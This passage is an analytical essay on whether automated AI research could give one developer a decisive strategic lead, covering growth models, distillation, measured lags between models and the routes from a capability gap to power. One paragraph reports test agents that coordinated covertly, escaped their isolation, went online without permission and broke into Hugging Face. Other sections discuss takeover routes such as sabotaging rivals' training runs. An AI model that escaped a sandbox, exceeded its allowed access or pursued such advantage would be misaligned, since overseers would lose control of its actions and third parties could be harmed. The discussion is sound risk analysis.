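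Coordination is another limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two teams doing the same research produce no more than one, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Standard growth models, including Davidson and Houlden's, allow for some duplication but assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds.

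AI research also has steps that must happen in sequence. With enough chips, a developer could run ten thousand week-long experiments at once, but if each experiment depended on the result of the one before, it could complete only 52 in a year. Faster chips or better methods could shorten each step, but more researchers could not. AI researchers might coordinate more easily than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and results instantly. Trammell expects this to allow one large but limited jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. Identical systems also tend to make the same mistakes, and he remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

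Progress then depends on how fast developers improve their methods for dividing and combining research. Trammell calls these methods parallelization technology.

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual growth model still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI software in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
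- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In the last case, two developers that had both automated their research would progress at the same faster rate, and the capability gap created by a head start would stay the same. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case is true. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

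### Spurts and losses

Progress may also accelerate for a while and then stop because AI systems are better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts". Suppose that training uses two processes that each take half the compute, and AI systems make one of them a hundred times more efficient. Training then needs 50.5 units of compute instead of 100, so overall efficiency almost doubles. The process that AI has not improved uses 50 of those units, so further work on the other one would save almost nothing.

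Some processes also have little room to improve. If the basic programs that run calculations on chips already use half of the chips' theoretical capacity, no researcher can make them more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether a change works takes few resources, as when developers make a model cheaper to run. Testing a new model design takes more. The measured share of AI-written code, or fast progress on one optimisation problem, could therefore reflect a spurt that will soon end.

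In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement is already happening but loses too much to friction to cause a fast takeoff. AI agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many improvements work together without damaging the model elsewhere. Lambert estimates that the last 1 to 3 percent of performance accounts for over 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training. He also expects each additional agent to help less, since a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. People at the top of each company will also still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips. He therefore expects AI progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

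Much of Lambert's argument concerns the period before full automation. If AI systems could plan hundreds of projects as well as the best researchers do, a shortage of people able to plan them would not matter. He thinks AI systems will soon meet the same difficulty, but gives little evidence beyond the similarity of their ideas. His points about judgement and control of resources are stronger objections to the first premise, that AI will do most or all of the research, than to the third. Davidson and Houlden exclude both by assumption.

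Data could also slow progress if AI systems need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years to collect. A Forethought researcher looked for strong data limits of this kind and doubted that they would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

### Ceilings of different heights

Once developers can no longer shorten each round of improvement, Ord expects growth to continue at a steady exponential rate, much faster than before automation, and then level off as software approaches a ceiling. The capability gap between two developers a few months apart would widen during the acceleration, hold steady during the exponential phase and close as both neared the ceiling.

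Ord warns that AI systems that made research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the pace never increased further. Many of the dangers of a fast takeoff would remain.

He also distinguishes several limits that discussions of the subject often merge. Intelligence itself may have a limit, since even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems. The limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data could stop software progress well below that level. A weakness in the AI system that began the explosion might stop progress even earlier, so explosions that start from different systems may end at different levels.

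### The largest possible gap, and how it closes

A ceiling on software caps the capability gap and lets the rival catch up once the leader slows down. The figures in the table come from the simple growth model, not a published forecast. They use the earlier example, with *r* at 1.5, a rival three months behind and the same starting pace, but software can improve only 1,000-fold after full automation. In one column, progress follows the growth model until it suddenly stops at the ceiling. In the other, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling, as Davidson and Houlden assume.

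| Months since the leader's full automation | Gap if progress stops suddenly at the ceiling | Gap if *r* falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 29 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 1 | 1.2 |

With a sudden stop, the gap peaks at about 36 shortly before the twelfth month and closes three months later. If *r* falls steadily, the gap never exceeds about 3, because the leader begins to slow after only a tenfold improvement. The gap also takes much longer to close, because both developers approach the ceiling slowly.

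The two cases differ more when the ceiling is higher. If software could improve a million-fold, the gap would peak at about 14,000 with a sudden stop, and at about 5 if *r* fell steadily. With a ceiling of tenfold, the most that Erdil and Barnett expect, the peaks would be about 3.4 and 2.2. So the largest gap depends both on how far away software's limits are and on how returns change as software nears them, which nobody has measured.

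These examples start at a modest pace. Davidson and Houlden expect research to become about eight times faster as soon as automation is complete, and that jump alone can open a wide gap. The next calculation, also not a published result, uses their middle values for all four inputs and, like them, counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. When a rival three months behind completes its own automation, the leader's software is about 500 times better, meaning it is worth 500 times as many AI researchers. The gap peaks at about 900-fold two or three months later, then falls to about 40-fold one year after the leader's automation and below 3-fold after two years. If the initial speed-up were 2-fold instead of 8-fold, the gap would be only about 4-fold when the rival automated its research.

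The 900-fold peak gap arises mainly because the leader has three months of very fast research before the rival has any. The feedback between software and research contributes little. At these middle values, *r* drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, and the pace of progress never rises more than about a third above its initial level. Retraining could shrink the gap considerably, since a developer with three-month training runs would complete only one new system in those three months.

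All these calculations assume that both developers face the same ceiling. If the limit comes from the laws of physics or from neural networks in general, the rival eventually catches up. If it comes from training data or from the system that began the explosion, as Ord thinks possible, the rival might stop at a lower level. A leader with better data could then stay ahead after both had stopped improving, more because of its data than its three-month head start.

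## How rivals could keep up with a leader

The worked example has so far assumed that the rival learns nothing from the leader. The fourth premise allows some copying, as long as rivals copy more slowly than the leader improves. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI, has questioned whether copying would be that slow. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. If OpenAI then sells access to GPT-8, a rival can use it to build GPT-9. The rival now has the better system and has spent far less on research, because it didn't have to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill was responding to Amodei's argument that AI systems that build their successors could make the American lead over China last.

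His example makes this look too easy. A GPT-8 customer can put the model to work but doesn't learn how OpenAI trained it, and would have to work out much of that before building anything better. The customer also needs its own chips for experiments and training. But the objection still matters even if the rival never overtakes the leader. If both developers use the same number of the same AI researchers, they add to their cumulative research at the same rate. The leader's head start stays the same size while each developer's total grows, so the capability gap narrows even as progress accelerates.

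The table applies this to the worked example, where *r* is 1.5 and the rival is three months behind. The figures come from the simple growth model, not a published study. They assume that, starting three months after the leader reaches full automation, the rival can rent as many copies of the leader's model as the leader uses for its own research.

| Months left until T | Gap if the leader sells each new model at once | Gap if it waits one month | Gap if it waits three months |
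|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 8 | 64 |

The last column is the same as the earlier result with no copying, because a three-month-old model from the leader is no better than what the rival has built by then. So Whitfill is right about a leader that sells its best model immediately, but wrong about one that can delay each release by the length of its lead.

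### Whether a leader could keep its best model from rivals

Commenters who answered Whitfill expected the leader to use its best model only inside the company. This needs no enforcement, and in the table even a one-month delay lets the gap widen again. But the leader gives up revenue, which pays for chips. If its lead is only a few weeks, another company will soon sell an equivalent model, and from then on the leader loses customers without keeping anything from its rivals.

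The leader could also sell weaker general models, which amounts to a delay, or very capable models that do only one kind of work. The second would be hard, because the skills customers pay for most are also the ones AI research needs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly collecting Claude's outputs to train their own models, targeting capabilities such as coding, reasoning through long tasks and using tools.

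Another suggestion was to limit how much outsiders can use a model, which could stop a rival from using the leader's AI as its research staff. At Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens per working day, a million AI researchers would use 500 billion tokens a day, or 5 percent of what OpenAI can generate. Any seller would notice an order of that size. But the limit would have to be tight. Suppose the rival in the worked example has as many chips as the leader, runs its own AI researchers on them, and also rents a tenth as many copies of the leader's newest model as the leader uses. The gap a month before T would then be about 4 instead of 64.

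Usage limits are much less effective against distillation, because a rival needs far fewer tokens to train on a model's outputs than to use the model as a workforce. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. OpenAI could generate 100 billion tokens in about fifteen minutes. No company could stay in business with limits low enough to prevent distillation.

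The remaining option is to forbid competitors from using the model at all. Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how a developer could do this, legally or technically. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, yet it counted more than 16 million exchanges that the three companies made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

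Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic has an interest in this account, which it uses to argue for limits on chip exports, but a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own ban failed. The ban did some good, since Anthropic identified MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Detection would probably work better against a rival that needed a whole research workforce than against one that needed only training examples.

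### Which channels speed up with the leader

Rivals can learn what is possible from a leader's products, even if nobody explains how they work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first one did. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. How quickly rivals get such clues depends on how quickly the leader releases products. Rivals then have to do research to work out the method, and this step speeds up as their own AI improves, not as the leader's does. After that, a new training run takes perhaps three months, however well they understand the method.

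Rivals can respond much faster through distillation, training on the leader's outputs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rival can therefore keep collecting outputs from the leader's newest model for as long as the leader sells it. The rival still has to train on those outputs, and the resulting model is weaker than the original. R1 answers 71.5 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while a model of similar size distilled from it scored 62.1 percent and one about 25 times smaller scored 33.8 percent. According to Epoch AI, strong reasoning also usually requires large-scale learning by trial and error, which the rival has to do itself. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it.

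How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is disputed. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Lambert disagrees in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, which discusses the model Moonshot announced in July 2026. He thinks distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to the model and credits good engineering. Moonshot itself reports that new designs, data and training recipes made K3 about 2.5 times more efficient than its predecessor, K2. Lambert also thinks the company gained from aiming to catch up, which takes fewer resources than inventing the next method. This matters for the fourth premise because a leader that restricts access to its model still cannot stop a rival from being good at research.

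Ideas spread more slowly through publication. A design called Gated Delta Networks, developed largely in universities, appeared in late 2024 and had reached frontier models by mid-2026. Publication also helps the leader, which reads its rivals' papers. If the leader's own AI systems made most of the discoveries, published papers would contain less of what rivals needed to know.

Releasing a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, is a stronger form of publication because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own chips, without an account that the developer could ban. Every rival with enough chips therefore has access to AI at least as capable as the best open model. How fast this minimum rises depends on how fast open developers improve their models and whether they keep releasing the best ones. In July 2026 Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI, and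 Alibaba, which had kept its largest models closed, promised to release the weights of the next one. Other companies have moved away from open models. Mark Zuckerberg argued for them in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first.

Open models could also slow the leader down. Lambert argues that these cheap alternatives cut the profits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and make investors less willing to fund them, so they have less to spend on future models. He doesn't expect this to stop either company.

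Staff moves happen at human pace and probably favour the leaders. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Automation would make staff moves even less useful to rivals. A researcher who takes three months to change employers arrives with three-month-old knowledge. At today's pace much of that knowledge is still useful, but in the worked example, if the researcher arrived three months before T, the software they knew would be eight times less efficient than the leader's latest. People would also know less about how the newest systems worked if AI had designed them.

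Rivals could erase a lead by stealing the leader's model, however fast AI progresses. But Kokotajlo and Davidson both expect spying to become harder once AI systems have replaced the people who know the secrets.

### Whether copying could keep up with superhuman AI

While discussing whether one country could outgrow the world, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how quickly rivals could copy a leader's technology. Kokotajlo thought that even if a leading country made progress a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new product and work out how to make it. Davidson replied that someone copying a technology has more clues than its inventor had. If AI made invention a hundred times faster, he saw no reason why copying should speed up less.

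Kokotajlo then realised that he and Davidson were imagining different situations. Davidson assumed that both sides had similarly capable AI, and Kokotajlo accepted that copying might then be almost a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo had assumed that one side had superhuman AI and the other was still months away from it. A rival six months behind might copy faster than people can, but more slowly than the leader could invent. In the AI 2027 scenario, when the leader's algorithms improve a hundred times faster than people could improve them, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Even if a rival could copy a product in a month or two, the copy would probably be obsolete.

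Davidson estimated that six months at that pace amounts to about six factors of ten in effective compute, which might equal having a thousand times as many researchers who think four times faster and are much smarter. He conceded that copying could plausibly be too slow for a country that had to rely on the weaker AI. But the country might not have to, because competition between two closely matched American projects could lead them to sell access to foreign companies. A company that earned its money by selling AI would also gain from customers who used it to copy other firms' inventions, whereas a single project that made all the inventions itself would have a strong reason to refuse them. A rival could also catch up later, once software progress neared its limits.

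In the growth model's worked example, a rival with as many chips as the leader and a three-month delay catches up before T if copying makes its research more than 1.3 times as productive as the leader's. This threshold rises to about 1.9 for a six-month delay. For a rival three months behind with only a tenth of the leader's chips, it is 13, which is more than the several-fold gain that Epoch AI expects from distillation. These results support Davidson when two well-funded developers are a few months apart, and Kokotajlo when the rival is much further behind or much poorer. They assume that copying continues to give the rival this advantage, which requires the leader to keep supplying something to copy.

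### How far behind rivals are now

Measured leads in 2026 are mostly between three and seven months. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model on its capabilities index was not significantly better. The open models were four months behind on average, or six if they had to score strictly higher than the earlier leader. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. By the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, 8 points correspond to about 3.4 times as much training compute.

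Several other estimates are similar:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on METR's time horizons. Mozilla campaigns for open models.
- Lambert thought K3 had cut the lag from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

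These figures probably understate how far followers lag. Epoch AI notes that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may come from outside companies running open models badly, lowering their scores on private tests. Applying the full correction to Epoch AI's average would raise the lag from four months to nearly eight.

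Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period was American. This comparison differs somewhat from the one between open and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open.

The lag also varies by skill. For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly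 seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has few simulations of this kind. It also warns that the short-task result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in April from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

In May Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot announced K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But K3 was weaker in cyber capabilities. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes jointly tested it and found it far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks,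 though ahead of GLM-5.2. A rival can be close on general tests and still be well behind on the abilities that would matter most for a decisive lead.

Epoch AI counted 17 models that held the top position on its index after GPT-4, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model reached 100. Some changes of leader rest on differences too small to be statistically significant, so a stricter count would lengthen several of the leads. The count is also by model, so a company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and was replaced by o1, which led for another 98, so OpenAI held the top position for more than six months.

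### Why later leads could be different

People still direct the research at all of these companies. The data show how quickly rivals catch up when both sides have human researchers, read the same papers and can buy one another's products. Full automation could change each of these conditions. Epoch AI thinks leading companies' use of their own best AI to speed up research makes at most a noticeable difference today. It expects the effect to grow within a few years and widen the capability gap even if the difference in compute stays the same.

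If AI progress sped up, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in capability. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag implies that they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If that length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long.

Every published lag also compares only models that companies have chosen to release or let others test. Epoch AI points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, and list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, as unreleased. In July Lambert ranked Google DeepMind seventh among developers based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small model. That was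 a fair ranking of products, but it didn't cover what the company used internally. Governments can also widen the gap between the models companies have and those the public can use. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the American government's unpredictable approach to granting access to advanced models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol has pushed users towards Chinese open models. The companies could lose customers this way without losing any of their technical lead.

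If a company voluntarily stops training its newest system while it fixes a safety problem, its real lead shrinks, even though its released model can stay at the top of the rankings. In the worked example, a leader that stopped all research for one month would cut its time lead from three months to two, and the gap when the leader was one month from divergence would be 27 instead of 64. If the company paused only releases and continued its research, it would keep its lead, and rivals would lose their best source of things to copy. Rivals and governments would need to know which kind of pause it was, but public rankings would look the same either way.

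## When a lead becomes decisive

The growth models do not cover the fifth premise, that a wide capability gap gives its holder power over rivals. They do not model what better software would let a developer do to others.

### What the word requires

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to achieve complete world domination, so an actor can have one and never use it. The advantage must hold against the whole world, so a company far ahead of its nearest competitor does not have one if the armed forces of a few countries could still shut it down.

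EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the surroundings, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than threatening destruction, because a ruler may have to withstand every existing and future attack. A group that could kill millions but could not survive the response would be extremely dangerous without having a decisive advantage.

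Market dominance is much weaker than a decisive lead. A company that sold nine tenths of the world's AI services would still depend on electricity, on chip suppliers and on a government that could break it up. Even an enormous lead may end before its holder gains anything permanent. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not come to rule the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a post-war plan that would have secured American dominance for a generation collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western allies could outvote him in the Security Council. Bostrom argues there that many of the things that stop people from exploiting such an advantage would not stop an AI system. For example, an AI system might be willing to stake everything it has on an even chance of doubling it, which people hesitate to do.

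Whether a lead is decisive depends on the size of the capability gap, how long it lasts and how quickly the leader can turn it into military, economic or political power. Suppose a leader with a gap of size $G$ needs $C(G)$ months to gain power that its rivals cannot undo. The lead is decisive if, for some $G$, the gap stays at or above $G$ for more than $C(G)$ months.

On this test, accelerating progress helps a leader less than the size of the gap suggests. In the worked example where software progress stops suddenly at a ceiling, the gap peaks at about 36-fold, but it stays above eightfold for only about three and a half months and above 30-fold for about twelve days. A leader that needed half a year to convert an eightfold advantage into a decisive one would not have enough time.

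### Routes that run at software speed

Chan and colleagues argue that a modest military lead could become decisive because courts, rival companies and rival states restrain an actor only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They don't say how large the lead would have to be or how long it would have to last.

Their example is cyberspace, where an attacker needs little besides computers and skill. An incident from July 2026 shows how quickly AI systems can act there. OpenAI had given cyber tests to roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues describe this as a warning about losing control of AI systems. It is also relevant to the fifth premise, because the agents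 organised the attack themselves, without orders. But breaking into one company doesn't show that AI systems could disable a state's armed forces.

Defenders can use AI too, and Chan and colleagues expect attacks and countermeasures in largely digital areas to speed up together. That is reassuring when both sides have similar systems, but less so after an intelligence explosion, when the defender's AI might be years behind the attacker's. The defender's safety would then depend on older protections, such as disconnecting important machines from networks.

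Persuasion and planning could also work fast, because a group that used them to seize a government would take over an existing army and economy and wouldn't have to build factories. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with privileged or secret access to the strongest systems could target the most important decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation, so a group trying to seize power would have fewer people to win over. But the group would control only one country, and Bostrom's test requires control of all of them.

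### Far ahead in code, level elsewhere

The software gap in the growth model measures how much AI research a developer can do, but power over rivals might depend on quite different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback behind an intelligence explosion requires only narrow capabilities, so software progress can accelerate while AI systems slowly become more useful in hospitals, factories or ministries.

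Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each further improvement in software. If that gain shrinks fast enough, they do not accelerate even though software does. In the simple model with *r* at 1.5, software that has improved 50-fold is improving about 3.7 times as fast as at the start. If each percent of software progress then adds only 27 percent as much to broad capabilities as it did at first, broad capabilities are improving no faster than on the day of full automation.

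Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI systems learn quickly where they can check their own answers, as in software, games and mathematics, and more slowly where they need messy real-world data. A developer might be far ahead in solving famous mathematical problems and finding new materials by computation, yet lack broad power because its systems were still mediocre at running a supply chain or negotiating a treaty.

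There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, the narrow systems might discover something that broadens them, such as algorithms that learn from very little data and keep learning while in use, which Cunningham and colleagues mention. Second, attacking computer networks consists largely of writing and testing code, so it is probably among the first abilities to improve. Chan and colleagues also name cyber and mathematics as areas where AI could become superhuman long before it does so generally. Even a narrow leader might therefore have the fastest route to military power.

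Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a small difference in technical skill between developers could open large gaps in effective capabilities and power. They ask readers to imagine Anthropic or the American government with vastly better capabilities than anyone else. They raise this as a possibility and give no estimate.

### What software cannot hurry

Most military and economic power consists of physical things. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need new supply chains and regulators must approve the results. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives some of these times. The last column below shows how much faster each step would have to be to fit into four months, the length of the hard case at the end of this section.

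| Step | Time it takes now | Speed-up needed to fit into four months |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading AI model | About 3 months | None |
| Building a data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years | 4- to 17-fold |
| Building a chip factory | 2.5 to 6.5 years | 8- to 20-fold |
| Spreading a technology from 10 to 50 percent of users (smartphones) | 4 years | 12-fold |

AI could shorten all of these by improving designs, finding suppliers and managing construction. But concrete would still take time to set, and people could still refuse to cooperate. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

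This delay is shorter for some uses of AI than for others. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. A group with a lead in AI capabilities may therefore be able to cause great destruction much sooner than it could rule.

Nuclear weapons make that difference crucial. A state that can still launch a few missiles after an attack can do more damage than conquest is worth, however good the attacker's software is. To remove that threat, a leader would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, disable the systems that command them, or shoot down the missiles. Cyber operations might reach the command systems, but the other tasks need sensors and interceptors that have to be built in large numbers. The leader would also need to be almost certain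 of success, since a single failure could destroy several of its cities, and it could not rehearse against the real target. An AI system that accepted the coin flip in Bostrom's example might attack without that certainty.

### Outgrowing rivals instead of overpowering them

Deterrence can prevent one country from conquering another, but not from outproducing it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of RAND, studies this slower route to a decisive lead. It defines an economic advantage as decisive once the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time to matter.

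The model tracks a leading and a following bloc and the gaps between them in technology, in the use of AI and in computer hardware. The equation for technology is

$$\frac{d\,\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the technology gap and $\Delta z$ is the gap in how widely each bloc uses AI, both in logarithms. The term $\phi$ is the leader's head start, which fades after a set period, and $\beta$ is how much a bloc learns from using AI. The most important parameter is $\lambda$. If it is negative, rivals catch up when nothing else intervenes, and if it is positive, the technology gap widens on its own, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. In two further equations, better technology spreads the use of AI and higher income pays for hardware.

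Sytsma counts a simulated run as extreme if the leader's income per person reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. With a 100-fold gap, if the leader could spend a tenth of its output on hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's total output. The table shows the share of 4,000 simulated runs that met the 100-fold threshold.

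| Length of the head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

About a fifth of runs returned to parity, regardless of the length of the head start. In the rest, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. A lead can therefore reinforce itself without becoming decisive on any timescale that matters to a government.

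These shares depend heavily on the range that Sytsma chose for $\lambda$. The simulations draw it evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight have a positive value. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda$. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with a positive $\lambda$ reached the gap, compared with 5 percent of the others. A reader who thought $\lambda$ had a one-in-four chance of being positive would expect about 24 percent of histories to reach the gap, instead of the 51 percent in the simulation.

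The upper end of the range is also doubtful. Sytsma takes Eth and Davidson's idea that automated research could make the leader's software improve about four times as fast, then assumes that half of software progress counts and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying, which gives about 0.5. But this calculation gives a fixed yearly advantage, while the model multiplies it by the size of the gap, so the advantage keeps growing. A fixed advantage below about 0.23, nearly half of the positive range, would not produce a 100-fold gap in 20 years without help from the other feedbacks.

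A positive $\lambda$ means that the gap widens even after rivals have copied what they can, so it already assumes that the second and fourth premises hold. The simulation is most useful for testing what follows if they do, and extreme economic divergence usually follows within 20 years. This only partly supports the fifth premise in the software-only case, because the simulated leader also begins ahead in hardware and in the use of AI. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every job and that its owners can control it. Sytsma states that this kind of economic advantage is not coercive power. A shorter essay with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that the model leaves out alliances and third countries, and notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded.

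### Rivals that act first

Sytsma also simulates a follower that responds once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest response, restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of runs where the advantage came from accumulated wealth and hardware, but in only 12 percent of runs with an intelligence explosion. When the follower acted earlier, it worked in about a quarter of the explosion runs, but the benefit fell quickly with delay.

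A government that believed this would have a strong reason to act before the gap opened, and it might go beyond trade measures. Chan and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper on superintelligence strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, write that the prospect of a decisive lead could encourage rivals to take or threaten preemptive action. They recommend that governments make clear in advance whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research, and run war games to prepare.

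Pre-emption works against the fifth premise, since a rival that sabotages the leader's data centres may stop it from ever converting its lead. The danger exists even if the premise is false, because a rival that wrongly expects a decisive lead might attack as readily as one that is right. Software-only progress makes such mistakes more likely because it needs no new buildings for satellites to photograph. Chan and colleagues point out that outsiders may see nothing even when automation inside a company is well advanced. A rival that cannot see this progress could act too late, or assume the worst and act too early.

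### A 50-fold gap for four months

Suppose a leader's software is 50 times as good as its nearest rival's for four months, and both have the same number of chips. Davidson and Houlden's middle values imply a larger, longer-lasting gap, while the gap in the worked example with a ceiling never reaches 50 times.

If the gain is entirely in cheaper AI labour, a rival that could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers would face a leader running the equivalent of a billion. In four months, the leader's AI researchers would do over 300 million years' worth of work. If the gain goes into more capable systems instead, a 50-fold gap is worth about 25 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. That is about one and a half times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, or roughly two years of progress at the recent pace.

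Two years is a large lead, but much less than the thirty years of industrial progress in Kokotajlo's example. Nobody knows how to convert between the two. A lead of this size would probably be enough to win most contests that depend on code, but probably not enough by itself to defeat an army.

In four months, the leader has time to train one new frontier model but not to finish a data centre on today's schedules. A gap that closes after four months belongs with the RAND runs that returned to parity. Between 39 and 53 percent of RAND's runs with head starts of three or six months ended in extreme divergence, but in those runs the gap kept widening for years after the head start ended.

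The economic route to a decisive lead is too slow. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a 50-fold improvement in software made that compute worth 50 times as much, it would be worth $2.5 trillion a year, or about 2.5 percent of world output. That estimate is generous, because the price of AI work would fall as the supply grew. The leader might become the richest company in history and still not outgrow a large country before its rival caught up.

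The remaining routes are through software. The leader could use its four months to attack the rival's AI research by corrupting its training runs or disabling its data centres. If this worked, the gap would grow beyond four months, and the leader could repeat the attack from a stronger position each time. The leader could also help a faction take control of a government that already had nuclear weapons. Either route could make the lead decisive, but the leader would need to have planned the operation before the gap opened, because four months leaves little time to discover what the new systems can do and decide to use them. An attack on the rival's data centres might also be treated by that rival's government as an act of war.

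A 50-fold gap that lasts four months is therefore probably not decisive unless the leader can use it to make the gap last. Widening the gap would help much less. Even with a 500-fold gap, the leader could not finish a new data centre in four months unless AI had also made construction about four times faster.

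## Whether fast takeoff and a decisive lead are one risk factor or two

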